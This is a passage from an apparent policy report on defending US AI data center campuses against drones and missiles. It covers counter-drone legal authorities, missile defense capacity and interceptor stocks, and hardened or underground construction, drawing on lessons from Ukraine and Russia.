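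A tenant might get some protection without its own designation if the surrounding base is a covered facility. Troops could stop a drone over the tenant's campus if it threatened the base. Their authority would be less certain if the drone threatened only the tenant's chillers, because the law requires a threat to the covered facility. But a commander with less than two minutes to decide may not know where the drone is heading and could reasonably treat it as a threat to the base.

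Moving the base fence to leave the campus outside it, as the Air Force prefers, would weaken the argument that the campus is part of the base. Commanders could still defend the campus, since they may now act against drones beyond the fence. But the base might place its sensors and weapons around its runway or weapons storage, too far away to protect the campus.

Before signing a lease, a tenant should ask whether the military's counter-drone authority covers its parcel, who would respond and where the equipment would be. The tenant's own guards could not use that authority unless they worked under a Defense Department contract and completed the required training. The authority expires at the end of 2030, so a company with a 50-year lease would depend on Congress to renew it.

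### Energy Department sites

The Energy Department has similar powers but can use them at fewer places. *Protection of certain nuclear facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* (10 U.S.C. 6227) covers facilities that the National Nuclear Security Administration owns or has under contract, along with nuclear weapons laboratories and production plants. The energy secretary must also identify each facility as covered.

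Savannah River is the best candidate for protection under this law among the sites on offer because it belongs to the nuclear weapons agency. But Amentum's data center there might not count as a facility that the agency owns or has under contract, since the government would lease out the land and a company would own the building. Paducah is outside the agency, so its tenants probably cannot rely on this law. The same is true of the parcels at Oak Ridge and Idaho, unless the government can tie them to a nuclear weapons facility.

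### Local police and the training bottleneck

The SAFER SKIES Act, which President Trump signed in December 2025, provides another legal basis for stopping drones, regardless of who owns the land. It lets trained state, local, tribal and territorial police disable drones to protect critical infrastructure, among other purposes. It also broadened the powers of the Justice and Homeland Security Departments, which can now act against drones to enforce the law or protect the public as well as to defend covered facilities.

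An interim rule that took effect in July 2026 sets out how police can use the new power. Officers can qualify to detect drones by taking an online course of about an hour. Most officers must complete a two-week course at an FBI center in Alabama before they can disable drones. Contractors cannot qualify, so a company could not send its private guards to the course.

Police normally need an approved plan for each operation, but a critical infrastructure site can have a standing plan for up to 365 days. The rule defines critical infrastructure by the harm its loss would cause, so a very large campus might qualify even though the data center industry is not a designated sector. Police must notify the FAA within five minutes of activating a system to disable drones and report any action within 48 hours.

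DroneXL reports that the government expects to start with tools that detect drones and take control of them by radio. Police with only those tools could stop many hobby drones, but not one that flies without a radio link. The wireless industry is challenging how federal regulators define jamming, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), so the rules on radio equipment may change.

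Training is the more immediate problem. By July 1, 2026, the FBI center had trained only 61 officers from 46 agencies to disable drones. An FBI official said in August that about 500 officers had trained since the rule took effect, so the pace has increased. But the government expects about 1,500 agencies to qualify to detect drones within two years, and many may also want to stop them.

Crenshaw and Roberti call the single training site an unnecessary bottleneck and want the attorney general to approve others, which the interim rule allows. In October, 29 governors asked for more training (Walsh, 2026, *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*). More graduates would help a campus only if some of them were on duty there with equipment, because officers who set out from a police station after the first alarm would usually arrive too late.

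### Aircraft safety and the November 2026 agreement

Even an agency with clear legal authority can endanger aircraft. In February 2026, the FAA closed the airspace around El Paso's airport for several hours after another agency used a counter-drone laser without telling the FAA. The Pentagon and the FAA then tested a laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, according to DefenseScoop. In April, the FAA (2026) concluded that the laser did not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft and that proper safety controls were in place.

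On November 9, the Departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice announced an agreement to coordinate counter-drone work. They will consult the FAA and the Federal Communications Commission when they develop counter-drone systems. The FAA will assess the safety risks and can restrict the airspace if it wants more protection, according to Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026).

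The agreement may speed up deployment of lasers or jammers near airports. Vincent reports that the departments did not publish the agreement's text. Their announcement does not mention any new power for data center owners, and an agreement among departments could not by itself change which sites the law covers.

### The proposal to give private owners counter-drone powers

Representative Matt Van Epps of Tennessee and Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas have proposed the Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act, which would let owners of designated facilities use jammers, nets, guns, directed-energy weapons and other counter-drone tools. Cotton told the Daily Caller News Foundation that large AI data centers could qualify if the Department of Homeland Security designated them as high-risk sites after consulting the Energy Department. Owners could act only against a credible threat, and the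 government would oversee training and the choice of equipment.

The practical argument for the bill is that a company's guards are already at the campus, so they could respond within the minute or two available. The bill would also make federal land less important, because an owner on private land could get powers that now depend on having soldiers or trained police nearby. Some European governments are starting to give infrastructure companies similar powers, according to Reuters' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026).

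Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy objects that the bill would give a government power to companies with little public accountability. She also says it would create a "federally subsidized security perimeter" for some of the world's richest technology companies. The size of that subsidy is uncertain. Cotton and Van Epps describe the bill as giving owners legal powers rather than money, so the public cost would depend mainly on who paid for training, oversight and equipment.

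Her concern about accountability is harder to answer. The military has already shot down another agency's drone by mistake, and private guards would have to make the same quick judgments around hobbyists, news crews and police aircraft. Allowing owners only to detect drones and take control of them would reduce the danger from falling debris and stray shots, but owners could not then stop a drone that flies without a radio link.

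## Defense against missiles

Russia, China and North Korea have nuclear missiles that can reach any AI data center campus in the United States. One air-defense battery could do little against them, so the case for putting a battery beside a campus depends mostly on the threat from conventional missiles. For now, probably only Russia can reach Idaho, Tennessee or Texas with those.

None of the bases offered to data center developers appears to have permanent missile defenses. The Army has few missile defense batteries and fired much of its interceptor stock in the Iran war, so protecting a campus would mean taking a battery from another task. Golden Dome, the planned national missile defense, might eventually cover inland campuses, but no published official plan mentions them.

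### Which missiles can reach an inland campus

A ballistic missile fires its engines for the first few minutes and then follows a high arc to its target. Those that can fly more than 5,500 kilometers are called intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). A cruise missile flies through the atmosphere like a small pilotless aircraft and can stay low to avoid radar. A hypersonic missile maneuvers at more than five times the speed of sound, which makes its path hard to predict. One important type is the glide vehicle, which a rocket carries up and releases to glide at altitudes of 15 to 50 kilometers.

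A data center cannot move, so an attacker can program its location into any of these weapons in advance. The table shows who could use each type against Idaho, Tennessee or Texas. Its sources are a threat chart from the Defense Intelligence Agency (2025) and *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot* (2026), Senate testimony by the head of US Northern Command.

| Weapon | Russia | China | North Korea |
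|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range ballistic missiles, mostly nuclear | All three states | All three states | All three states |
| Cruise missiles | Probably all three, if the launcher comes close enough | Not yet; Alaska, Hawaii and the West Coast come first | None reported |
| Hypersonic missiles | Glide vehicles on ICBMs can reach all three; other types reach parts of the country | A conventional glide vehicle can reach Alaska | None reported |

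Iran has no missile that can reach the United States from its own territory. Guillot told senators that the destruction of Iran's space-launch program had probably eliminated its best route to an ICBM.

The cruise missile threat is likely to grow. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimates that China has about 1,000 land-attack cruise missiles and Russia 300 to 600, and expects each to have 5,000 by 2035. These are approximate total stocks, not the number either country could launch at the United States at once. China needs submarines or bombers that can get close enough to launch them, which Guillot expects it to have in the coming years. Idaho is the closest of the three states to the Pacific.

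### What distance and nuclear deterrence already contribute

Oak Ridge and Abilene are each roughly 500 kilometers from the nearest coast, and Idaho National Laboratory is about 900. A cruise missile flying at an airliner's speed would take more than half an hour to travel 500 kilometers inland, which could give fighter aircraft time to shoot it down. Outside the Washington area, defense against cruise missiles depends almost entirely on fighters, according to The War Zone's *Canada Joining Iron Dome Missile Defense Plan Would Be Welcome*. But someone has to detect the missile first, and the nearest fighters may be far away.

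Nuclear deterrence is the strongest protection against ballistic missiles. Radar cannot show whether a missile's warhead is nuclear, so even a conventionally armed ICBM heading for Texas would look like the start of a nuclear war. Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard told Congress in March 2026 that the US nuclear deterrent was still keeping the country safe from strategic threats.

Deterrence is less certain against conventional cruise missiles. In 2021, Colonel Kristopher Struve of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command, said rivals believed they could strike the United States with conventional weapons without starting a nuclear war (The War Zone, *Surface To Air Missiles Now Needed To Protect Critical U.S. Infrastructure*). Guillot also described a Russian doctrine of firing conventional cruise missiles at North American infrastructure to weaken political will, slow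 troop movements and end a war on Russia's terms.

A campus defense would therefore be most useful against a limited cruise missile attack during a war already under way between the United States and Russia, or later China. Even then, an attacker might prefer to strike ports, airfields and power plants, because their loss would slow US forces sooner.

### Bases without missile batteries

The systems around Washington, D.C., are the only permanently deployed ground-based air defenses in the continental United States, according to The War Zone. The bases offered to developers in California, Texas, Utah and elsewhere therefore have no such defenses to protect a data center.

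A missile unit does not necessarily protect the base where it is stationed. In October 2020, soldiers from a Patriot unit at Fort Hood, one of the bases the Army has offered to developers, practiced deploying to a commercial airport in College Station, Texas. Patriot units like this one train at their home base and leave when commanders need them elsewhere. The exercise also showed that the Army can set up a battery at a civilian site, so a campus would not have to be on a base to receive one.

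The United States has a standing defense against ICBMs, with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, according to Military Times (2025). It protects a data center on private land as much as one on a base. If crews fired two interceptors at each incoming missile, they could engage 22 missiles. Russia has about 350 ICBMs and China about 400, so this defense is useful mainly against a small attack, such as one from North Korea.

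### What a battery consists of

A point defense protects one site or a small area. Its radar finds and tracks incoming missiles, a command post decides which ones to engage, and launchers fire the interceptors. The defense also needs crews for every shift, generators, and trucks that bring more interceptors to reload the launchers.

Jalopnik's *America's Capitol Is Guarded By Norwegian Surface-To-Air Missiles* reports that NASAMS, the missile system around Washington, has radars and cameras at several locations, which send data to a shared command post. The capital also has short-range Avenger launchers, and National Guard units have taken turns running its air defense operations center since 2003, according to the National Guard. A similar defense for a data center campus would need land and crews outside the campus for as long as the threat lasted.

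The table compares NASAMS with the Army's two main missile defense systems, Patriot and THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense). The THAAD figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army and the Golden Dome Program* (2026).

| System | What it is for | Reach | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASAMS | Aircraft, cruise missiles | Tens of kilometers | Ballistic missiles |
| Patriot | Aircraft, cruise missiles, shorter-range ballistic missiles, some drones | Tens of kilometers, less against ballistic missiles | ICBMs |
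| THAAD | Short-, medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles | 150 to 200 kilometers | Cruise missiles and drones |

THAAD has the longest range but is poorly suited to defending an inland campus. Most of the ballistic missiles it can stop could not reach Tennessee from Russia or China, and most of the ballistic missiles that could are ICBMs, which THAAD was not built to stop. Patriot or NASAMS would be more useful because both can stop cruise missiles. However, a ground radar cannot detect missiles below the horizon, so the crew might have only a few minutes' warning of a low-flying missile.

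### Ten missiles and twenty interceptors

Suppose each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping a missile, and the crew fires two at every missile. The chance that both miss is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, so the crew has a 96 percent chance of stopping each missile.

If ten missiles arrive, the chance of stopping all ten is 0.96^10, or about 66 percent, by the same formula as for drones. That leaves about a one-in-three chance that at least one gets through, even though the crew has fired 20 interceptors. The 80 percent success rate per interceptor is an illustration, not a measured rate for any system.

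| Interceptors available for ten missiles | Chance of stopping all ten |
|---|---|
| 10 (one each) | 11% |
| 16 (two at six missiles, one at the other four) | 32% |
| 20 (two each) | 66% |
| 30 (three each) | 92% |

These figures assume that the shots are independent. If both interceptors fired at a missile always succeeded or failed together, for example because the radar was tracking a decoy, the second would add nothing, and the chance of stopping all ten missiles would fall back to 11 percent.

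### Prices and stocks

The Congressional Research Service reports an estimated cost of $1.792 billion for a Patriot battalion with four batteries and the newest radar and command system, or about $450 million per battery. It also cites an American Enterprise Institute estimate of $2.73 billion for one THAAD battery with 192 interceptors. The Congressional Budget Office, in *Costs of Implementing Recommendations of the 2019 Missile Defense Review*, had earlier estimated that a THAAD battery would cost about $800 million to buy and $30 million a year to run. Much of the difference may come from how many interceptors each estimate includes.

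The current Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3 MSE, costs $3.9 million, according to Small Wars Journal. The 20 shots in the example would cost $78 million. For fiscal 2027, the Army requested 850 THAAD interceptors and $11.4 billion for the THAAD program. That is about $13 million per interceptor, or less if some of the money was for other equipment.

The shortage of interceptors is a bigger obstacle to defending a very large campus than cost. A Patriot battery costs less than half of one percent of the $100 billion that the developers plan to spend at Paducah. Small Wars Journal reports that the United States had 2,330 PAC-3 MSE interceptors before the Iran war and used 1,060 to 1,430 of them in 39 days. A new one takes about three and a half years to arrive.

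Fighting later resumed, and stocks fell further. By late July 2026, analysts at the think tank CSIS estimated that 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors were left, about a third of the prewar number, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). They put THAAD interceptors at 234 to 278, down from 452. Park warns in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that the shortage may force US forces to take more risks when intercepting missiles, and that it weakens readiness for a war with China. Firing one interceptor at each missile instead of two would save interceptors, but in the ten-missile example it cuts the chance of stopping them all from 66 to 11 percent.

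The Pentagon has agreed with manufacturers to triple production of Patriot seekers, the parts that guide an interceptor to its target, and to quadruple production of THAAD seekers. But the Army asked Congress to provide about 90 percent of its 2027 money for both interceptors through a special budget bill instead of the regular one, which makes the funding less certain.

### How planners choose which sites to defend

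Struve said it was infeasible to cover all of the United States and Canada with missile batteries, and thought enemies would find a way around such a system before the military finished building it. NORAD was instead working with the defense secretary's office and the National Security Council to decide where to put the few available batteries in a crisis. The first step was to harden critical sites and add backups. Batteries would then go to the most important sites that were still vulnerable.

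US air defense doctrine ranks sites by how critical they are, how easily an enemy could disable them and how likely the enemy is to attack them. Planners first list the sites that matter most, then make a shorter list of those they have enough batteries to defend.

A large AI campus would score high on vulnerability because its cooling plant and transformers are exposed. Its importance would depend on its use. A campus that processes intelligence for a war in progress might rank near a military headquarters. One that trains a commercial model might rank much lower, because losing it could be very expensive without immediately stopping any military operation. Companies would probably argue that the economy depends on their computing.

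The Army has eight THAAD batteries and does not plan to field more. The Congressional Research Service counts 15 active Patriot battalions, while Breaking Defense's *Army selects air defense unit to prepare for Golden Dome mission* (2026) gives 16. Both project that the total will reach 18. Putting one Patriot battery at each of the four largest US campuses would take a whole battalion, and assigning a single THAAD battery to defend them would take an eighth of the Army's total.

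Other commanders already want these units. In August 2026, the Army was preparing to set up a new Patriot battalion on Guam, a Pacific island that would be an important base in a war with China, according to The War Zone's *New Patriot Battalion To Bolster Guam’s Defenses Within Months*. Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who runs the Army's missile defense command, told Breaking Defense that the fighting in the Middle East was putting "a huge strain" on the air defense force and leaving it less time to train. A battery guarding a data center could not protect troops in the Middle East or on Guam, although the Army could move it if the threat changed.

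### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Trump ordered the national missile defense now called Golden Dome. It is supposed to combine sensors and interceptors on land, at sea and in space. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, said in August 2026 that it was on schedule for 2028 and had held two tests, according to Aerospace America.

Guetlein also named the first operational site, Fort Story in Virginia, but would not say where the others are or how many there will be. The site is part of a plan to protect East Coast population centers, including New York and Washington. Fort Story is more than 700 kilometers from Oak Ridge, well beyond the reach of any battery in the table above. The Army has picked one battalion-sized unit from its existing forces for the program, so Golden Dome will at first compete with other missions for the same soldiers.

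Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion through 2035. CBO estimates about $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would meet the goals in Trump's order. These figures cover different periods and probably different systems. CBO had to design its own version because the Pentagon has not published what it intends to build.

Interceptors in space account for more than 60 percent of CBO's total cost estimate for Golden Dome. They would have to hit an ICBM within three to five minutes of launch, while its engines were still burning, but satellites in low orbit don't stay over the launch site. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that CBO therefore estimates the system would need 7,800 interceptors to engage just ten ICBMs at once, and that each would have to be replaced after about five years. Guetlein has said he will drop this layer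 if it proves unaffordable.

CBO's version would also have 35 regional sites with THAAD, Patriot and ship-type interceptors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. CBO chose that number to give the whole country some protection in the last stage of a missile's flight. Campuses in Idaho, Tennessee and Texas would benefit whether or not they were on federal land. However, CBO warns that Russia or China could overwhelm the system with a large attack, and that other countries might respond to the system by building more missiles.

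Official descriptions of Golden Dome do not mention commercial data centers as sites to defend. Marc Berkowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for space policy, told Congress in April 2026 that Golden Dome would protect "critical infrastructure" along with citizens and the country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, according to the Department of War. That phrase could include AI campuses, although the industry still lacks an official designation as critical infrastructure. Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout* reports that the first phase focuses more narrowly on deterring a strike on US leaders and a limited attack by a rogue state.

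The proposals to defend data centers, such as the Foreign Policy Research Institute's "National Compute Nodes", come from outside Golden Dome. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, calls applying Golden Dome's approach to AI data centers the logical next step, but writes that the Pentagon "hasn't yet taken" it. Technology companies are, however, possible suppliers to Golden Dome. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is in talks to protect data for Trump’s $185bn Golden Dome*, cites a Bloomberg report that Google may help secure the system's data.

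## Underground and reinforced construction

Concrete and earth can protect parts of an AI data center campus against drones and flying fragments at a much lower cost than air defenses. Ukraine has built more than 200 concrete shelters around key grid equipment, and most of the evidence suggests that they work. The cooling plant is harder to protect because it has to stay open to the air.

Buried computer halls that draw a gigawatt of power would still send about a gigawatt of heat to the surface, and an attacker could stop the campus by hitting the equipment that releases it. Deep burial could therefore protect the chips, but it probably could not keep a very large campus running through an attack.

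### From nets to deep rock

The measures below run roughly from cheap to expensive, although the price of each depends on how much of the campus the owner covers.

| Measure | What it resists | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Screens and nets | Observation; small drones | Everything, if the attacker uses larger drones or missiles |
| Blast walls and earth banks | Blast and fragments from near misses; vehicles | Anything a weapon can hit from above |
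| Reinforced roofs and shells | Attack drones; missile fragments | Equipment that needs open air; all of it, against large warheads |
| Spacing between buildings | Damage to several buildings from one weapon; spreading fire | Each building on its own |
| Spare parts | Nothing, but they shorten the outage | Everything, until crews install them |
| Shallow burial | Drones and many conventional missiles | Entrances, vents and cooling; the halls, against penetrating bombs |
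| Deep rock | Nearly all conventional weapons | Entrances, cooling plant, power and fiber lines |

Nets are quick to put up. Russian data center operators have begun installing them, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026). A net can catch a small drone or set off its charge a few meters from the equipment. It would probably not stop a large drone such as a Shahed. Screens can make a particular machine harder to pick out, but they cannot hide the campus.

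Walls and earth banks help protect equipment from near misses. Oleksandr Kharchenko, who directs an energy research center in Kyiv, says in Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukraine’s energy vulnerability* that explosions 10 to 30 meters from equipment are more common than direct hits, and that fragments from 20 meters away are often enough to disable it. A wall around a transformer or generator stops many of those fragments.

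A reinforced roof has to withstand the explosion itself, and it doesn't protect chillers mounted on top of it. The owner could move the chillers into the yard and put walls around them, but a solid cover would block the air they need.

Spacing prevents one explosion from damaging two buildings. It requires more land and longer pipes and cables, but has little effect on computing, since a signal crosses a kilometer of fiber in about five microseconds. The United Arab Emirates is considering spacing on a national scale. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that officials will probably replace most of a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi with data centers across the country. They may put some underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains. Reuters could not determine how this would affect cost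 or timing, and G42, the company leading the project, said work was going as planned.

Small earth-covered shelters can go up quickly. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that after Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, satellite images showed ten earth-covered bunkers at Russia's Khalino airbase, and new aircraft shelters went up within days at the Saki base. A shelter for a computer hall would take much longer to build because, unlike an aircraft shelter, it needs chilled water and a steady supply of electricity.

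### Ukraine's shelters for substations

Russia has attacked Ukraine's power grid since 2022, and Ukraine has responded with the largest recent program of passive protection for civilian equipment. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine completes first phase of power grid armor* (2025), a main substation occupies 20 to 70 hectares, too large an area to roof over, so the state grid company Ukrenergo concentrates on protecting the transformers rather than whole sites.

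| Level | What Ukraine builds | What it should stop | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sandbags and gabions, which are wire cages filled with rock or sand | Debris and fragments | 90 facilities in 21 regions |
| 2 | Concrete structures around transformers | Direct drone hits and missile fragments | 235 shelters by November 2026 |
| 3 | Much heavier structures | Direct missile strikes | Begun at 22 substations, with plans to finish one or two |

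Ukrinform's *Second-level protection has proven its effectiveness at energy facilities* reports that some concrete shelters have survived up to 20 drone hits and some have survived missile strikes. The source is Denys Shmyhal, the energy minister, who has an interest in defending the program. Kharchenko, who is outside the government, similarly says that a site he visited was still operating in the morning after six Shaheds flew at it overnight.

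Shmyhal said a concrete shelter costs less than one Patriot interceptor, which he priced at about $3 million. Unlike an interceptor, which works only once, the shelter can take another hit. If a gigawatt campus had ten main transformers, sheltering them all would cost less than $30 million at Ukrainian prices, though US construction would probably cost more.

Protection against missiles has proved much more expensive. Kharchenko says it costs three to four times as much as the equipment inside, and that Ukraine in effect gave it up. LB.ua (2024) quotes a deputy prime minister as saying that it essentially meant building new substations, and that only air defenses can protect something as large as a thermal power plant. The gas plants planned for US campuses would have the same problem.

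Some work on the heaviest protection continued, though Shmyhal called it "still an experiment", according to UNN. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield it from Russian attacks* reports that by February 2026 Ukrenergo had one substation in an underground concrete bunker and was building a second, at tens of millions of dollars each. The company has nearly 100 key substations, so burying all of them would cost billions. It had spent about $300 million on concrete shields for its transformers by the end of 2025. The front-line region of Zaporizhzhia is also burying transformers at two substations, according to Aris (2026), *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes*.

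#### How Russia adapted

Russia now tends to attack substation equipment that the concrete does not cover. Ivan Yuryk, a member of Ukrenergo's management board, told a conference in November that Russia was using missiles with cluster warheads against the open areas of substations. These warheads scatter small explosives over the switches, relays and measuring equipment around the sheltered transformers. Crews can repair much of the damage from an ordinary strike in two or three hours, but damage from these attacks takes far longer to repair, according to the Ukrainian news site DSnews (2026).

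Serhii Nahorniak, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's energy committee, says Russia no longer tries to break the concrete shelters around transformers and instead sends jet-powered drones at transformers protected only by gabions. He told Radio NV that only a third of Ukrenergo's transformers were inside concrete, according to Texty.org.ua (2026). A year earlier, Ukrenergo put the share at more than half. The two figures may cover different equipment, but by either one, Russia could still target many transformers that had no concrete shelter.

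One of the program's best results is hard to interpret. Shmyhal said that a ballistic missile had hit a sheltered site only once in six months, Ukrinform (November 2026) reported. That could mean that the shelters deter attacks or that Russia had easier targets. It doesn't show that the concrete can withstand ballistic missiles. Russia hit more than 800 pieces of energy equipment between September and the end of October, and Ukraine lost 350 of them, according to LB.ua (October 2026).

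If a US campus owner sheltered only the transformers, an attacker might likewise move on to the switchgear or the chillers. Ukraine has had some success burying small but vital parts. Nahorniak says Ukrenergo's three underground buildings for protective relays, which detect faults and disconnect equipment, have worked well. He counts 84 substations and wants one of these buildings at each.

#### Spares and slow construction

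Ukraine relies on spare equipment as much as on concrete. Shmyhal said regional depots had supplied more than 8,000 tonnes of equipment, which let crews restore sites in days rather than months. Yuryk said Ukrenergo had received more than a billion euros in donations since 2022, and that its first priority for the money was restocking emergency equipment. Few factories make high-voltage equipment, so the company still waits a long time for orders. Russia's change of tactics suggests that a campus needs spare switches and relays as well as a spare transformer, all stored well away from the originals.

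The program has also been slow and badly run. According to a state audit summarized in Komersant Ukrainian's *Protection of Ukraine's energy facilities is incomplete* (2025), the government planned to spend 35.9 billion hryvnias in 2023 and 2024 but used only 18.7 billion. At the end of 2024, the drone shelters were less than 75 percent ready and the missile shelters less than 25 percent. In the Kyiv region, officials had finished none of 26 planned shelters by November 2026, according to the magazine Focus (2026). Ukrinform (14 November 2026) reported the regional administration's reply that the shelters were 40 percent ready in July and that work slowed later. Aris adds that a kickback scheme took money meant for sheltering nuclear plants' substations.

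Some of these delays would not occur in peacetime, when crews do not have to stop for air raids. But Ukrenergo also had to switch equipment off in stages so that crews could build around it. A new campus can avoid these shutdowns if the owner includes the shelters in the original design.

### The attacks on Russian data centers

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones began hitting data centers in Russia, in response to Russian strikes on data centers in Kyiv. Within a week they hit three of the six data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest search company, and then one belonging to Sberbank, the country's largest bank. IT industry sources expected replacing Yandex's damaged equipment to take up to six months, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026).

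Fire and smoke probably did much of the damage to Yandex's three supercomputers. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) explains that soot may have reached the electronics through cooling systems that draw in outside air. Cleaning the electronics could take months, and replacing the Nvidia chips could take years because Russia has trouble buying them.

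If the cooling system brings outside air into the hall, soot could ruin the computers even under a roof that no drone can break. The newest AI campuses are less exposed because they mostly use liquid cooling. They still need some fresh air, so an owner worried about fire nearby would want dampers to shut the intakes and filters to catch smoke.

Later in October, Russia's digital ministry approved guidance that sorts critical data centers into three categories. The top category covers sites whose loss would disrupt government for an hour or more, and new sites in it should be built underground or in bunkers. The Insider reports that protective structures should keep the cooling, power supply and server halls working. The measures could raise providers' prices by up to 10 percent. Rostelecom, the country's largest internet provider, already plans underground data centers and is in talks with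 the mining company Nornickel about building one together, according to Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026).

### Why a gigawatt is hard to bury

The chips for a gigawatt data center would fit underground fairly easily, because they would fill only 10,000 racks at 100 kilowatts each, but removing their heat would be difficult. Ukraine can enclose a transformer in concrete because a large transformer turns less than one percent of the power passing through it into heat. A computer hall turns nearly all of its power into heat, and rock conducts heat too slowly to absorb it.

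A one-gigawatt campus releases a billion joules of heat per second. Warming a cubic meter of air, which weighs about 1.2 kilograms, by 15 °C takes about 18,000 joules, so removing the heat with air would require about 55,000 cubic meters every second. At 10 meters per second, that flow would need an intake opening of about 5,500 square meters, roughly the combined cross-section of 70 two-lane road tunnels, and an exhaust opening at least as large.

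Evaporating water removes much more heat. Each kilogram absorbs about 2.45 million joules as it evaporates, so removing a gigawatt of heat takes about 408 kilograms per second, or 35,000 cubic meters a day. Cooling towers use more because operators must also flush out the minerals that evaporation leaves behind. The towers still need on the order of 20,000 cubic meters of air per second, depending on the weather, to carry the vapor away.

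| Way to remove 1 GW | Flow required | What remains at the surface |
|---|---|---|
| Air warmed by 15 °C | 55,000 m³ of air per second | Very large intakes and exhausts |
| Evaporation | 35,000 m³ of water per day, plus air | Cooling towers and a water supply |
| Closed water loop warmed by 10 °C | 24 m³ per second, reused | Chillers or dry coolers |
| Sea, lake or river water warmed by 10 °C | 24 m³ per second, returned | Intake and outfall |

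A closed water loop is the most practical way to get the heat out of the rock. The holes in the rock could be small, because with water flowing at 2.5 meters per second, about ten pipes a little over a meter wide could carry it up and ten more could bring it back. But the chillers or dry coolers on the surface would still need about as much air as before, and an attacker could hit them without touching the bunker.

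A data center near deep, cold water would not need most of that equipment. It would need intake and outfall pipes, which are smaller and easier to protect than fields of chillers. Nuclear power stations already discharge this much heat or more into rivers and seas. However, few inland sites have enough water, and the Idaho desert does not.

The owner could also store cold water underground for use if the surface cooling plant failed. Absorbing a gigawatt of heat for one hour would warm about 43,000 cubic meters of water by 20 °C. A full day would require about a million cubic meters, which might take up as much space as the computers. At 10 megawatts, the one-hour tank would last more than four days, so a bunker could keep a small, important service running or let operators shut down the rest in an orderly way.

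An underground data center also needs power. Burying the chips does not protect the substation, and gas turbines underground would need their own air supply and exhaust. The entrances have to be large enough for racks and heavy electrical equipment. A builder can place several entrances, vents and pipe routes far apart so that no single hit closes the site, but each one adds digging and needs its own protection.

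### How much rock, and at what price

Ten thousand racks would need 100,000 square meters of floor, at 10 square meters each to leave room for aisles, pumps and electrical equipment. With a 10-meter ceiling, that means excavating a million cubic meters of rock. Copying the layout of the Abilene campus would take more. Its buildings cover about a tenth of 875 acres and hold 824 megawatts of computing, which implies about 4.3 million cubic meters per gigawatt at the same height. Neither figure includes access tunnels.

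The first phase of Singapore's Jurong Rock Caverns, an oil store beneath the seabed, cost about 950 million Singapore dollars, or roughly $750 million when it opened in 2014. Workers dug out about 3.5 million cubic meters of rock, so the cost was about $215 per cubic meter. At that rate, caverns for a gigawatt of data center capacity would cost $215 million to $925 million.

The true cost would be higher because oil caverns, unlike data centers, do not need dry air, level floors or ventilation. Prices have also risen since 2014, and tunneling in the United States is unusually expensive. At five times the Jurong price, digging would cost about $1 billion to $5 billion. That is still a modest part of a campus that costs tens of billions, so the cost of digging alone would not rule out burial. The stronger objection is that the owner would still have to defend the cooling plant.

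### Existing underground data centers

Most underground data centers are in old mines, caves or military shelters (Miller, 2026, *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*). Reusing such a space avoids most of the digging but limits the data center's size and location. The table compares three sites with the 1,037-megawatt AI campus at New Carlisle.

| Site | Setting | Approximate capacity | Share of New Carlisle |
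|---|---|---|---|
| Pionen, Stockholm | 1943 civil defense bunker, 30 meters down | 1.5 MW of cooling | 1/700 |
| Silo-style bunker, proposed in Kansas | Modeled on Atlas-F missile silos, about 60 meters deep | 3 MW, estimated | 1/350 |
| Lefdal, Norway | Former mine beside a fjord | Around 200 MW when fully developed | 1/5 |

The silo estimate assumes four floors of ordinary ten-kilowatt racks in a shaft 16 meters wide. Survival Condo, a Kansas company, has priced such bunkers at $45 million to $64 million, including living quarters, according to Semafor. The builders Semafor interviewed cited no completed data centers. A physicist told Semafor that the structure would probably survive a missile landing more than about 1,000 feet away, but a closer one would damage it.

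Lefdal is the only site in the table that comes close to the scale of an AI campus. It can grow that large because it has many existing mine chambers and uses cold fjord water for cooling. The best-known American example is Iron Mountain's former limestone mine at Boyers, Pennsylvania, where the company rents out 330,000 square feet (about 31,000 square meters) of data center space. That is less than a tenth of the floor area that Abilene's layout implies.

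Bunkers make more sense for data than for computing. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Semafor that companies could get good protection at "a fraction of the cost" by storing copies of their data at several sites. But copies of data cannot replace lost chips. John Bekisz of the security firm Guidepost Solutions says few data center companies are building underground, but many are adding protection above ground (Guidepost Solutions, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, 2026).

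### What depth did for Fordow

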